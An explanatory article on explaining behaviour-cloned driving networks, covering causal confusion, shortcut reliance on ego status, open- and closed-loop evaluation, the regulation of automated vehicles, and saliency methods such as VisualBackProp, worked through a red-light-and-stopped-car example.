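# Explaining driving networks that learn from camera images by imitation

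## What a cloned driving network is and what counts as explaining it

A behaviour-cloned driving network is a neural network that turns images from a car's cameras into a steering command or a planned path. It learns to do this by imitating recordings of human drivers. Engineers pair each recorded image with what the driver did at that moment, then adjust the network until its output is close to the driver's. The recordings show how hard the driver pressed the brake but not why, so the trained network can brake at a junction without containing anything that identifies what it braked for.

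Errors in older self-driving systems were easier to trace. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes these systems as pipelines of separate modules for perception, localisation, planning and control. Stanley, the car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, ran about thirty modules. When such a car misbehaves, an engineer can follow the error back to, say, a missed detection. An end-to-end network replaces the pipeline with one trained function from sensor input to driving output. It produces few intermediate results to inspect, so engineers mostly can't trace errors this way. But the network is free to use cues that no engineer would have listed. At night, for example, it could in principle infer a hidden car from headlights reflecting off other objects. Such cues may help the network drive, but they may also have no name, which would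 make its behaviour harder to explain.

### Copying the driver

The function from sensor input to driving output is the driving policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning of that function. Given $N$ recorded pairs of an observation $o_i$ and the expert driver's action $a_i$, training searches for the weights that make the average loss smallest:

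$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the two actions lie apart, for instance by their squared difference. Any policy with a low average counts as a success, whatever it relies on. If the drivers in the data mostly stopped at red lights behind other stopped cars, the formula barely separates a policy that responds to the light from one that responds to the car. (Reliance on a cue that merely accompanies the expert's action goes by the name of causal confusion.)

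The simplest well-documented case is PilotNet, originally called DAVE-2, which the chip maker NVIDIA built. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of driving with three cameras behind the windshield and recorded the driver's steering from the car's internal data bus. The network outputs $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, because $r$ is infinite when a car goes straight, as cars do most of the time. $1/r$ passes smoothly through zero, from negative for left turns to positive for right turns. Training minimises the mean squared error between the network's output and the driver's steering. The team kept only frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included extra frames of curves to offset a bias towards driving straight.

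Recordings of good driving alone would not have been enough, because a careful driver stays near the middle of the lane and the recordings hold few examples of getting back to it. A network that drifts a little therefore receives images unlike any in its training. Tampuu and colleagues describe this as distribution shift, which arises because the network's own outputs determine what it observes next once it is driving. To address this, the NVIDIA team added images in which the car appears off-centre or rotated, some from the left and right cameras and some made by warping. They paired each image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

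After training, the network needs only one front camera. The image passes through nine layers. The first normalises the pixel values by a fixed rule. The next five are convolutional layers, in which small filters (5 by 5 in the first three layers, 3 by 3 in the last two) slide across the input. Each filter produces a number, called an activation, at every position. The grid of activations from one filter is a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Three fully connected layers then combine the last feature maps into the single value $1/r$. The designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but they note that end-to-end training does not cleanly separate the two jobs.

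They also printed the activations of the first two layers for two pictures. For an unpaved road, the feature maps show the road's outline, although nobody had labelled road edges for the network. For a forest, they show mostly noise. This is good evidence of what the early layers respond to but rather weak evidence about the steering, since later layers could ignore the outline. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) went further by applying a saliency method, VisualBackProp, to PilotNet, hoping to improve the network and justify trust in it.

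### From one number to thousands of paths

PilotNet steers and does nothing else, so it cannot brake for anything. Networks that also control speed usually put out a trajectory, a series of future positions at fixed time steps, and many of the strong ones from 2025 and 2026 choose it from a list. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, write the choice as

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \; s(\tau, o)$$

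The planner gives every candidate path $\tau$ in the set $\mathcal{T}$ a score $s$ based on the observation $o$, and the car drives the path with the highest score.

Some planners use a fixed vocabulary of candidate trajectories, typically clustered from recorded human driving. *DriveSuprim* (2025) starts with 8,192 of them and filters these down to 256 before a finer comparison. Sun and colleagues combine 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles, which makes 262,144 trajectories, and discard most shapes and speeds before scoring any whole trajectory. Other planners generate new candidates for each scene. DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026), generates 64. The planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) generates 50, each with 20 points over five seconds. *Look Only Where You Plan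 for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (Que, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by adding three generated paths to a vocabulary of 8,192 and taking the best of the 8,195.

Not all of these are clones in the strict sense. Gagvani and colleagues train their scorer to predict how far each candidate lies from the path the human drove, and the system picks the candidate with the lowest prediction, so the scores are learned only from human driving. DrivoR uses the human path only to train its proposals. Its scorer learns six sub-scores, covering safety, comfort and progress among other things, from a rule-based program that has access to the true positions of everything in the scene.

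A chosen path is harder to explain than a steering value. A steering value is a single number, so one can ask which pixels raise or lower it. Explaining a path requires showing both why it was among the candidates and why it scored highest, and the answers can lie in different images. Kirby and colleagues found that generating paths relied on the front camera even for left turns, while scoring relied on the left or rear cameras, depending on how sharp the path was and how likely a collision was. The choice also depends on how the candidates' scores compare. Stopping can score highest because its own score rose or because the scores of all the paths that drive on fell. When the top two scores are close, a tiny change can put the car on a very different path.

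### Comparing with a recording, or letting the network drive

Open-loop evaluation feeds the network recorded observations and compares its outputs with the recording. The outputs don't affect the next image. In closed-loop evaluation, the outputs move a real or simulated car, and the next image depends on where it went. Bojarski and colleagues ran a limited closed-loop evaluation of PilotNet in 2016. Their simulator warped each frame of a recorded video to match where the network's steering would have put the car, and counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre.

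Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same planners very differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results for seven planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, all from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test over 220 short simulated routes. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score, 37.72 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the best score, 65.89, with an error of 0.92 metres.

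NAVSIM, a benchmark of real recorded scenes, is meant to do better without a full simulation. It rolls out one four-second plan among the recorded traffic and scores it on avoiding collisions and near misses, staying on the road, comfort and progress. Wang and colleagues found a high rank correlation, 0.90, between this score and closed-loop driving, but they compared only eight planners, with results taken from different papers. One planner, SafeDrive, still fell from third place to fifth, apparently because it drove too cautiously. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the original NAVSIM as open-loop because the network plans once and gets no feedback.

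For its second version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) rendered extra images in advance from positions the car might have reached after those four seconds. Images nearest to where the network's plan would have taken the car count most toward the score. Across 83 planners, the resulting scores explained about 80% of the variance in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop alternative.

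In closed-loop runs, the planner of Que and colleagues sometimes brought the car to a standstill with its own brake output. Comparing the planner's outputs with recordings would probably not reveal this, because the human in the recording always drives off again and the next frame comes whatever the planner outputs. An explanation that draws only on recordings has the same limitation, since it covers only situations that a human driver got the car into.

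### A red light and a stopped car

Suppose a network is driving a car towards a junction. The traffic light is red, another car is stopped at the stop line, and the network brakes. Either the light or the other car would be reason enough for a human driver to brake, and the network's output looks the same whichever one it responded to.

Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, adopt a definition from Doshi-Velez and Kortz: an explanation is a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions, which in this scene become:

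1. Which factor mattered, the light, the car ahead or something else?
2. Would the network have driven on if that factor had been absent?
3. Why does a similar scene get another decision, say a junction with a red light and no car, where the network rolls through?

Removing one possible cause of a stop from a scene can make that cause look irrelevant when it isn't. A network that would stop for either a red light or a car in the road still stops for the light if the car is erased from the image, and still stops for the car if the light is turned green instead. Separating the two causes takes four versions of the scene: both present, red light only, car only, and neither. A network that responds only to the light stops in the two versions with a red light, one that responds only to the car stops in the two with the car, and one that responds to either stops in three. If the network also stops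 when the light is green and the road is clear, something else is causing the stop. A likely cause is the motion of the vehicle the network is driving. The planner of Gagvani and colleagues receives four seconds of this motion along with the image, and a network with that input could simply continue a slowdown already under way.

The planner's total score may not show whether a path runs the light, hits the car, or does both, either. NAVSIM's second version multiplies its collision and traffic-light scores, so a path with both faults gets zero, the same as a path with only one. The sub-scores would show the difference if the planner predicts both, but DrivoR takes its sub-scores from the first version, which has none for traffic lights.

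An explanation can concern what the network perceived, how it weighed it, or what it decided, and these are often confused. Perception means that the activations carry information such as "red light" or "stopped car". Weighing is how much that information changed the output. The decision is the output itself, such as a path that ends behind the stopped car. Kirby and colleagues show attention maps in which different parts of DrivoR's front-camera representation concentrate on the lead vehicle and on the traffic light. This is decent evidence that the network registers both, but it doesn't show which one led the network to choose the stopping path. Gagvani and colleagues come closer to measuring weighing. They change a green light to red, hold everything else fixed, and find that the chosen path changes from driving on to a full stop. They show this result for one scene, so it may not hold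 in other traffic or at other speeds.

### The vocabulary of explanation

A post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map over PilotNet's camera image, is computed for a finished network that was not trained with explanation in mind. A network is interpretable by design if its builders gave it intermediate steps that a person can read, such as a stage that detects lights and vehicles before planning. Either approach can yield a local explanation, which covers one decision ("it stopped here because of the car"), or a global one, which covers the whole model ("it responds to stopped cars far more than to red lights"). A global explanation needs evidence from many scenes.

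When judging other people's explanations, the most important distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. A heat map that highlights a red light looks right to almost everyone, but it is unfaithful if the network braked for a car. A map that highlights empty asphalt may look like a malfunction and still be faithful. Zablocki and colleagues warn that developers may pick and tune post-hoc explanations to be persuasive. They regard transparent systems as faithful by design. That seems right for a system that is transparent throughout, but too generous for one with a single readable stage, because a network can display a detected red light and still plan its path from other features.

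A printout of PilotNet's roughly 250,000 weights would be a completely faithful description of the network, but a reader couldn't understand it. Every usable explanation therefore leaves something out. How much of an explanation someone can check depends partly on their access to the network. An outside investigator may have only its inputs and outputs, and usually only the developer can retrain it.

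| Method | What it could offer in the braking scene | Kind | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A heat map over the light, the car and the rest of the image | Post-hoc | Weights and activations, for most variants |
| Edited or counterfactual images | The decision with the light or the car changed | Post-hoc | Inputs and outputs; some ways of generating the images also use the weights |
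| Analysis of internal features | Groups of activations that respond to red lights or stopped cars, and the effect of altering them | Post-hoc | Weights and activations |
| Built-in attention | The weight the network gave to each image region | By design | Retraining |
| Intermediate outputs and sub-scores | Detected objects, and separate marks for each candidate path | By design | Retraining, usually with extra labels |
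| Stated reasons | A sentence such as "stopping for the red light" | By design | Retraining, usually with written reasons as examples |

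## Deciding who needs an explanation and what it must show

The usual case for explaining a driving network starts from the limits of testing:

1. A driving network will meet situations that nobody has tested.
2. Its training loss rewards closeness to recorded driving, which is only a proxy for driving safely.
3. A network can therefore score well by relying on cues that happen to accompany good driving, and those cues may fail in an untested situation.
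4. So anyone who has to predict its behaviour there needs to know what it relies on, as well as how it scored.

The claim about testing is hard to dispute. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a scene (wet road, red light, car ahead and so on) combine into more than a million scenes, but Bench2Drive has only 220 routes. The claim about the proxy needs more support, because a proxy can be good enough in practice. Much of the evidence that this one isn't good enough comes from research on causal confusion.

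### Right in 299 frames out of 300

Suppose a recording has 300 frames of a driver at a red light, and the driver's action changes only once, from "brake" to "go". A policy that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame matches the driver in 299 frames, missing only the change. A policy that responds to the light but misreads it in two frames matches the driver in only 298, so it gets a lower score. But when the first policy is driving, the previous action is its own, so once it has braked it keeps braking and never drives off.

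Researchers call this the copycat problem, after *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). It can arise whenever the input reveals the past action, whether through earlier frames, a speed reading or something visible in the image. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the last case with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the indicator is on. This fits the recordings very well but fails on the road, because the indicator only comes on after braking. The network drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information.

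The dashboard is a hypothetical example, but their experiments have the same structure. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of two control tasks and three Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. Both kinds of network made almost no errors on demonstrations held back from training. When the networks controlled the tasks and games, those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never performed as well. In Pong, the network with the on-screen number predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

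For driving, they reproduce results from Dequan Wang's team (2019), who trained networks in the game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's past positions. The network given past positions had a lower prediction error on held-out driving (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision figures have a wide spread, so this evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiments.

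De Haan and colleagues also note that recordings alone can't, in general, show which cues the expert responded to. They propose training one network that can run with any subset of the cues switched off, then either testing subsets in the environment or asking the expert what to do where the subsets lead to different actions. This found the right cues within tens of trial runs in the two control tasks, but they did not try it on realistic driving. Explaining a finished network is easier in one respect, because anyone who can run it can change its input, while nobody can rerun the human driver with a different light.

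Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion in more realistic conditions. They cloned an expert program that drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their network received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed, which it needed to learn when to accelerate or brake. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped from one moment to the next, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which they call the inertia problem. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as they added training data.

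To weaken the association, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes its visual layers to pick up cues such as free space and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart. A run on their benchmark, NoCrash, succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a serious collision, even if it runs a red light. A car could therefore do well without responding to traffic lights, and only the separate count of light violations would reveal this.

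### Good scores without a view of the traffic

The car's present motion can be enough for a policy to find this kind of shortcut, even without a history of past actions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network called Ego-MLP that gets no images. Its inputs are the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, together known as ego status, and a driving command. They tested it open-loop on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives. Over three seconds, its planned positions were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. The camera-based planners VAD and UniAD, which also receive ego status, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres.

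Speed alone is not enough, since a policy that continues straight at its current speed had an error of 0.83 metres. But about 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, which makes relying on speed an easy shortcut.

The team then blanked VAD's cameras. Its object detection score fell to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The team describes the planning as largely unaffected, which seems too generous given that the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised the planning error to 3.19 metres, so the speed reading clearly had far more influence than the cameras.

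Benchmark designers responded by removing easy scenes. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, describes a filter that drops every scene in which a policy of holding speed and direction scores above 80%. The filter cut that policy's average score from 79% to 22%, while human drivers score 95% on the remaining scenes.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) show that a planner can score well on NAVSIM without a view of the current traffic. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, the planner of Kirby and colleagues, with stored representations from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. These contain the road layout and some indication of how busy the place usually is, but nothing about the cars or lights there now. The altered planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. In the first stage of NAVSIM's second version, it scored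 100.0 for traffic-light compliance, compared with 99.8 with cameras.

They also looked at scenes in which the altered planner stopped at a crosswalk or a red light. In most of them, the car was already braking when the scene began, and the planner kept braking. So a network can stop correctly at a red light behind a stopped car without responding to either. A NAVSIM score therefore doesn't establish that a planner uses its cameras, but these results don't show that the original DrivoR ignores them. On Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and drives much longer routes, replacing the cameras lowered the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) degraded a driving model's images in several ways and also found that its apparent dependence on vision differed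 between tests, in this case open-loop and closed-loop ones.

A network can also register a hazard and still fail to act on it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. A simple classifier applied to the model's visual activations could distinguish the two scenes almost perfectly, yet 58.1% of the sampled paths entered the obstacle's space. Removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

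In a closed-loop test, a car driving ahead of the model was made to stop. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed somewhat but still hit the car in 13. Ordinary recordings would probably not have revealed the problem. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the sampled paths touched the object, mostly because the objects were vehicles parked at the curb and the model had no need to brake.

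Several groups have proposed remedies. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, mask the misleading cues, but tested this only on two simple control systems. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes a planner that handles the scene separately from the car's own motion. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), shortcut learning remains an open problem in end-to-end driving, and it is unclear whether newer language-based models achieve better closed-loop scores through causal reasoning or through new shortcuts.

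### Why crash data and tests may be better evidence

Someone could accept all this and still doubt that explanation is the right solution. People mainly want cars not to crash, and crash rates measure that directly, whatever the network relies on. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with crash rates for human drivers. They found that the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The researchers work for Waymo, but their comparison was peer reviewed, and no heat map could provide comparable evidence of safety.

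Explanations can also do harm. If a heat map wrongly credits the red light, an engineer who believes it may approve a network that will run the next red light on an empty road. Without the map, the engineer might have tested that case. (How to check a map for faithfulness, and whether explanations lead people to trust a car too much, are questions for later sections.)

Fleet data have limits too, especially for rare events. If the probability of a fatal crash is $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence from a record without deaths that the true rate is below $p$, this chance has to be at most 0.05:

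$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Even if nobody had died in 56.7 million miles, that record would rule out only rates above about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

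A newly updated model also has no miles of its own. The previous version's record is decent evidence if the update is small, but retraining may not be a small change. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds. One version was more likely to hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Waymo's record is also rather weak evidence about other companies' networks, or about its cars in places where they haven't driven.

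Scenario tests cover part of this gap, since a team can rerun them on every new version. They can also serve as explanations, as when running the four versions of the braking scene shows what the network responded to. Crash data and scenario tests should count for more than any developer's explanation in deciding whether a car is safe enough to release. Explanations are more useful for choosing what to test next and finding out why a test failed.

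### What each audience has to be able to conclude

How good an explanation has to be depends on who will act on it.

| Audience | What they must be able to conclude | How faithful it must be | When they need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What to change so that the fault goes away | A rough lead will do if a test follows | During development and after each retraining |
| Certifier | Whether the network relies on cues that hold throughout the approved conditions | High, across many scenes, and repeatable by an outsider | Before approval and before major updates |
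| Accident investigator | What produced this output, and what would have changed it | Very high, for one event | After a crash, from data saved at the time |
| Passenger | What the car is doing and whether to step in | Simple, but not false | Within seconds, or on request afterwards |

For an engineer, "it didn't brake for the stopped car" can describe three faults, which Cercola and colleagues separate. The model may not have registered the car, it may be unable to produce a suitable stopping path, or it may have registered the car without that information influencing the path enough. More training on detecting cars would help with a car the model missed, but probably not with one it had already registered. Alpamayo-1.5 had the third fault. When the team supplied the obstacle's exact position while the model was generating its path, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1%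 to 14.5%, without retraining.

A certifier needs to be able to choose the scenes used to test an explanation, because the explanation may not generalise beyond the examples a manufacturer chooses to show. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their network reacted better to vehicle models and colours that were common in its training data. "It stops for stopped cars" may therefore be true in the manufacturer's examples but false for an unusual truck.

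An investigator can test explanations of a crash only by rerunning the network on the inputs it received at the time. This requires the camera images, the car's motion, the exact software version and, for models that sample their paths at random, the random numbers they used. If the car did not save these, the investigator can at best explain what a similar network tends to do in a similar scene.

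Passengers need much less detail, but they may generalise from what they are told. If the display reads "stopping for red light" while the network is responding to the car ahead, the message is harmless at that junction. At the next red light, with no car in front, the network may not stop, and a passenger who believed the message may see no reason to brake.

### What the law requires

The main European, UN and British rules on automated driving mostly require records of events and evidence of safety. None of them expressly requires a manufacturer to show whether a car braked for the traffic light or for the car ahead.

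Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person (Article 22). Unlike a refused loan, a braking manoeuvre fits this description poorly, although a court might disagree if the manoeuvre injured someone. Only recital 71, which is not binding, explicitly mentions an explanation of an individual decision. After a crash, the ordinary right of access to personal data may be more useful, because it covers recorded images of an identifiable person.

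Article 2(2) of the EU AI Act (2024) exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval rules from most of the Act's direct duties. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, however, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include record-keeping and transparency. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers a list of uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not driving a car.

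Vehicle rules are more specific about records. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a time stamp and, where appropriate, a reason. The reason is a category, such as a driver override, so an investigator could not use it to identify which object the network responded to.

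EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires a similar log for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must also submit safety documentation, pass audits and tests, and report on vehicles in service. A January 2026 draft UN regulation on automated driving systems in general takes much the same approach. Neither the UN lane-keeping rules nor the EU regulation requires the car to store the network's internal activations or to give reasons for ordinary braking.

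The UK's Automated Vehicles Act (2024) allows a vehicle to count as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without human control. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Regulators can require companies to collect and share data, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. It does not prescribe a method of explanation. It leaves much of the detail to secondary legislation, and the government planned to have the full regime in place from the second half of 2027.

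## Computing a saliency map from a trained driving network

A saliency map is a heat map over the camera image that marks the regions estimated to have influenced the network's output. Most methods explain a single number, $F(o)$, so someone has to choose that number first. In the braking scene, this choice alone can determine whether the map marks the light, the car, both or neither.

### Choosing the number to explain

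PilotNet has only one output to explain, the steering value $1/r$, but a network that also controls speed has several. A map for steering would probably mark lane lines and road edges, since neither a red light nor a stopped car gives much reason to turn. A map for the brake command would be better for examining how the network responds to red lights and stopped cars, but a network that outputs a trajectory has no brake command to explain. A separate controller can turn the trajectory into driving commands, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes.

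The closest substitute is one point of the path, such as how far forward the car will be after three seconds. The light and the stopped car both shorten that distance, so their influence on it is negative. A map that displays only positive influence would leave out the things that made the car brake. Negating the distance fixes this.

With a trajectory-scoring planner, one can also explain the scores of the candidate paths. Take a toy planner with three candidates, and let $\ell$ and $c$ run from 0 to 1 according to how clearly a red light and a stopped car are visible:

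$$s_{\text{behind}} = 2, \qquad s_{\text{line}} = 3 - 4c, \qquad s_{\text{through}} = 5 - 4\ell - 4c$$

Stopping behind the car is safe whatever the scene contains, so its score is constant. Stopping at the line would hit the car, and driving through would hit the car and run the light. With both in view, the scores are 2, −1 and −3, and the planner stops behind the car. How much the light and the car matter depends on the number explained:

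| Number explained | Effect of the light | Effect of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Score of stopping behind the car | 0 | 0 |
| Its lead over stopping at the line | 0 | 4 |
| Its lead over driving through | 4 | 4 |

This planner stops if the image shows the light, the car or both. Only the chosen path's lead over driving through gives a map that fits this behaviour. The chosen path's score alone gives a blank map. The path's lead over the runner-up, stopping at the line, gives a map that marks only the car, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the planner would drive on if the car were gone.

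Real planners may score thousands of paths, so the second-best path is often nearly identical to the chosen one, perhaps stopping half a metre later. A saliency map for the difference between their scores would explain only why stopping half a metre earlier scored higher. To find out why the car braked, it's better to compare the chosen path with the best-scoring path that drives on, and to report which path that was.

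*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studies planners that predict separate scores for collisions, traffic-light compliance, progress and other criteria. A separate saliency map can be computed for each score. A map for the traffic-light score of the drive-through path could show whether the network used the light in computing that score, but not whether the score determined which path the planner chose.

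A saliency map can also explain the whole path at once. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, hide parts of the images and measure how far the planned trajectory moves from the original one. This distance works for hiding regions but not for gradients, because it is at its minimum, zero, on the original image, so its gradient there carries no information.

### VisualBackProp

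The method that NVIDIA applied to PilotNet avoids the choice of a number, at a price. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, wanted a debugging tool for steering networks that was fast enough to run while the car was driving. They assumed that deep layers contain less irrelevant information than shallow ones. But deep feature maps are coarse, so the method combines them with the sharper maps of the shallow layers:

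1. Average the feature maps of each convolutional layer into one map.
2. Scale the averaged map of the top layer up to the size of the layer below. This step is a deconvolution, which spreads each value over the patch that the filter covered. It keeps the layer's filter size and stride (the number of positions the filter moves at a time), but sets all weights to 1 and all biases to 0.
3. Multiply the result, position by position, by the averaged map of the layer below. The product is a mask.
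4. Scale the mask up and multiply again, layer by layer, until it reaches the size of the input image.
5. Normalise the final mask so that its values run from 0 to 1.

With $\bar{A}_l$ for the averaged map of layer $l$, $U$ for the scaling and $\odot$ for multiplication position by position, the repeated step is

$$M_{l-1} = U(M_l) \odot \bar{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \text{starting from } M_L = \bar{A}_L$$

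Suppose the upper map is 2 by 2 and the lower map is 4 by 4. With a 2 by 2 filter and a stride of 2, scaling up simply repeats each value in a 2 by 2 block:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&2&2 \\ 0&0&2&2 \\ 1&1&3&3 \\ 1&1&3&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&2&2 \\ 0&0&2&2 \\ 1&1&3&3 \\ 1&1&3&3 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 4&1&0&3 \\ 2&0&1&0 \\ 0&2&1&0 \\ 1&0&2&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&6 \\ 0&0&2&0 \\ 0&2&3&0 \\ 1&0&6&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

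The 4 in the top left corner, the largest value in the lower map, disappears because the upper map is zero there. A region stays bright only if every layer responds to it. If this were the last step, dividing by 6 would complete the map.

When Bojarski and colleagues ran the method on PilotNet in 2017, it marked dashed and solid lane lines and the bases of cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a road without lane lines it marked the parked cars along the edge, and on another road it marked the grass verge. It also marked a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained no such vehicle. The method ran on the test car's computer, and a monitor in the car showed the marked regions beneath the camera image. Shifting the marked regions sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, which indicates some connection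 between the marks and the steering.

For the 2016 experiments, the NVIDIA team trained two other steering networks on 190,000 images from a public dataset. Maps computed during training gradually concentrated on the lane markings. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left lane marking disappeared and the bright region moved to the right one. In a sharp turn where the steering was about 21 degrees off, the map highlighted a poor cue, which an engineer could investigate. Computing a map took 2.0 milliseconds on average, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method.

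None of VisualBackProp's five steps uses the fully connected layers or the steering value, so the map shows where activation is strong, which isn't the same as influence on a particular output. If an engineer kept PilotNet's convolutional layers but reversed the sign of its output, the car would steer left wherever it used to steer right, yet every map would stay the same. If a network computed steering and braking from the same convolutional layers, both outputs would also get the same map.

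The theory behind the method has the same limit. Bojarski and colleagues define a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer, not to the steering, and compare it with what VisualBackProp computes:

$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} \frac{a_e}{a_e + b_e}\, w_e, \qquad \phi_{\text{VBP}}(X) = c\,\gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

Here $\gamma(X)$ is the value of pixel $X$, $c$ is a constant, and $P$ runs over all paths from the pixel to that layer. Each connection $e$ on a path has a weight $w_e$ and leads to a neuron with activation $a_e$ and bias $b_e$. VisualBackProp leaves out the weights. The team argues that this makes little difference when the filters are small, because small filters create few paths. That seems doubtful, since weights can be negative, and VisualBackProp would then count a feature that suppresses the next layer's response as supporting it.

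Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, make the same criticism about the fully connected layers, so they pass the calculation back through those layers as well, setting the largest 10% of the weights to 1 and the rest to 0. They also normalise every layer, because a few very large activations can otherwise blur the map over the whole image. On an electric wheelchair that had learned to halt at a stop sign, the map marked the sign. But the remaining weights all count equally, so the map can't tell apart a feature that moves the wheelchair forward and one that holds it back.

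### Methods that start from the output

The other common methods begin with the chosen number $F$ and work backwards, so a different number can give a different map. The simplest is the plain gradient:

$$G_i = \left| \frac{\partial F(o)}{\partial o_i} \right|$$

This measures how much $F$ would change if pixel value $o_i$ changed very slightly. Computing it requires a differentiable network and one backward pass, which training already uses to adjust the weights. A single pass covers the pixels of all cameras.

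Small changes can be misleading, though. Suppose a network brakes fully for either a red light or a stopped car, with braking strength

$$B = 1 - (1-\ell)(1-c)$$

When both are clearly visible, $\ell = c = 1$, and both derivatives are zero because either cause is enough on its own. The plain gradient is therefore blank in the scene that needs explaining. In a real network it would more likely be faint noise, which normalisation stretches to full brightness. Bojarski and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a pixel can have a large gradient but contribute little.

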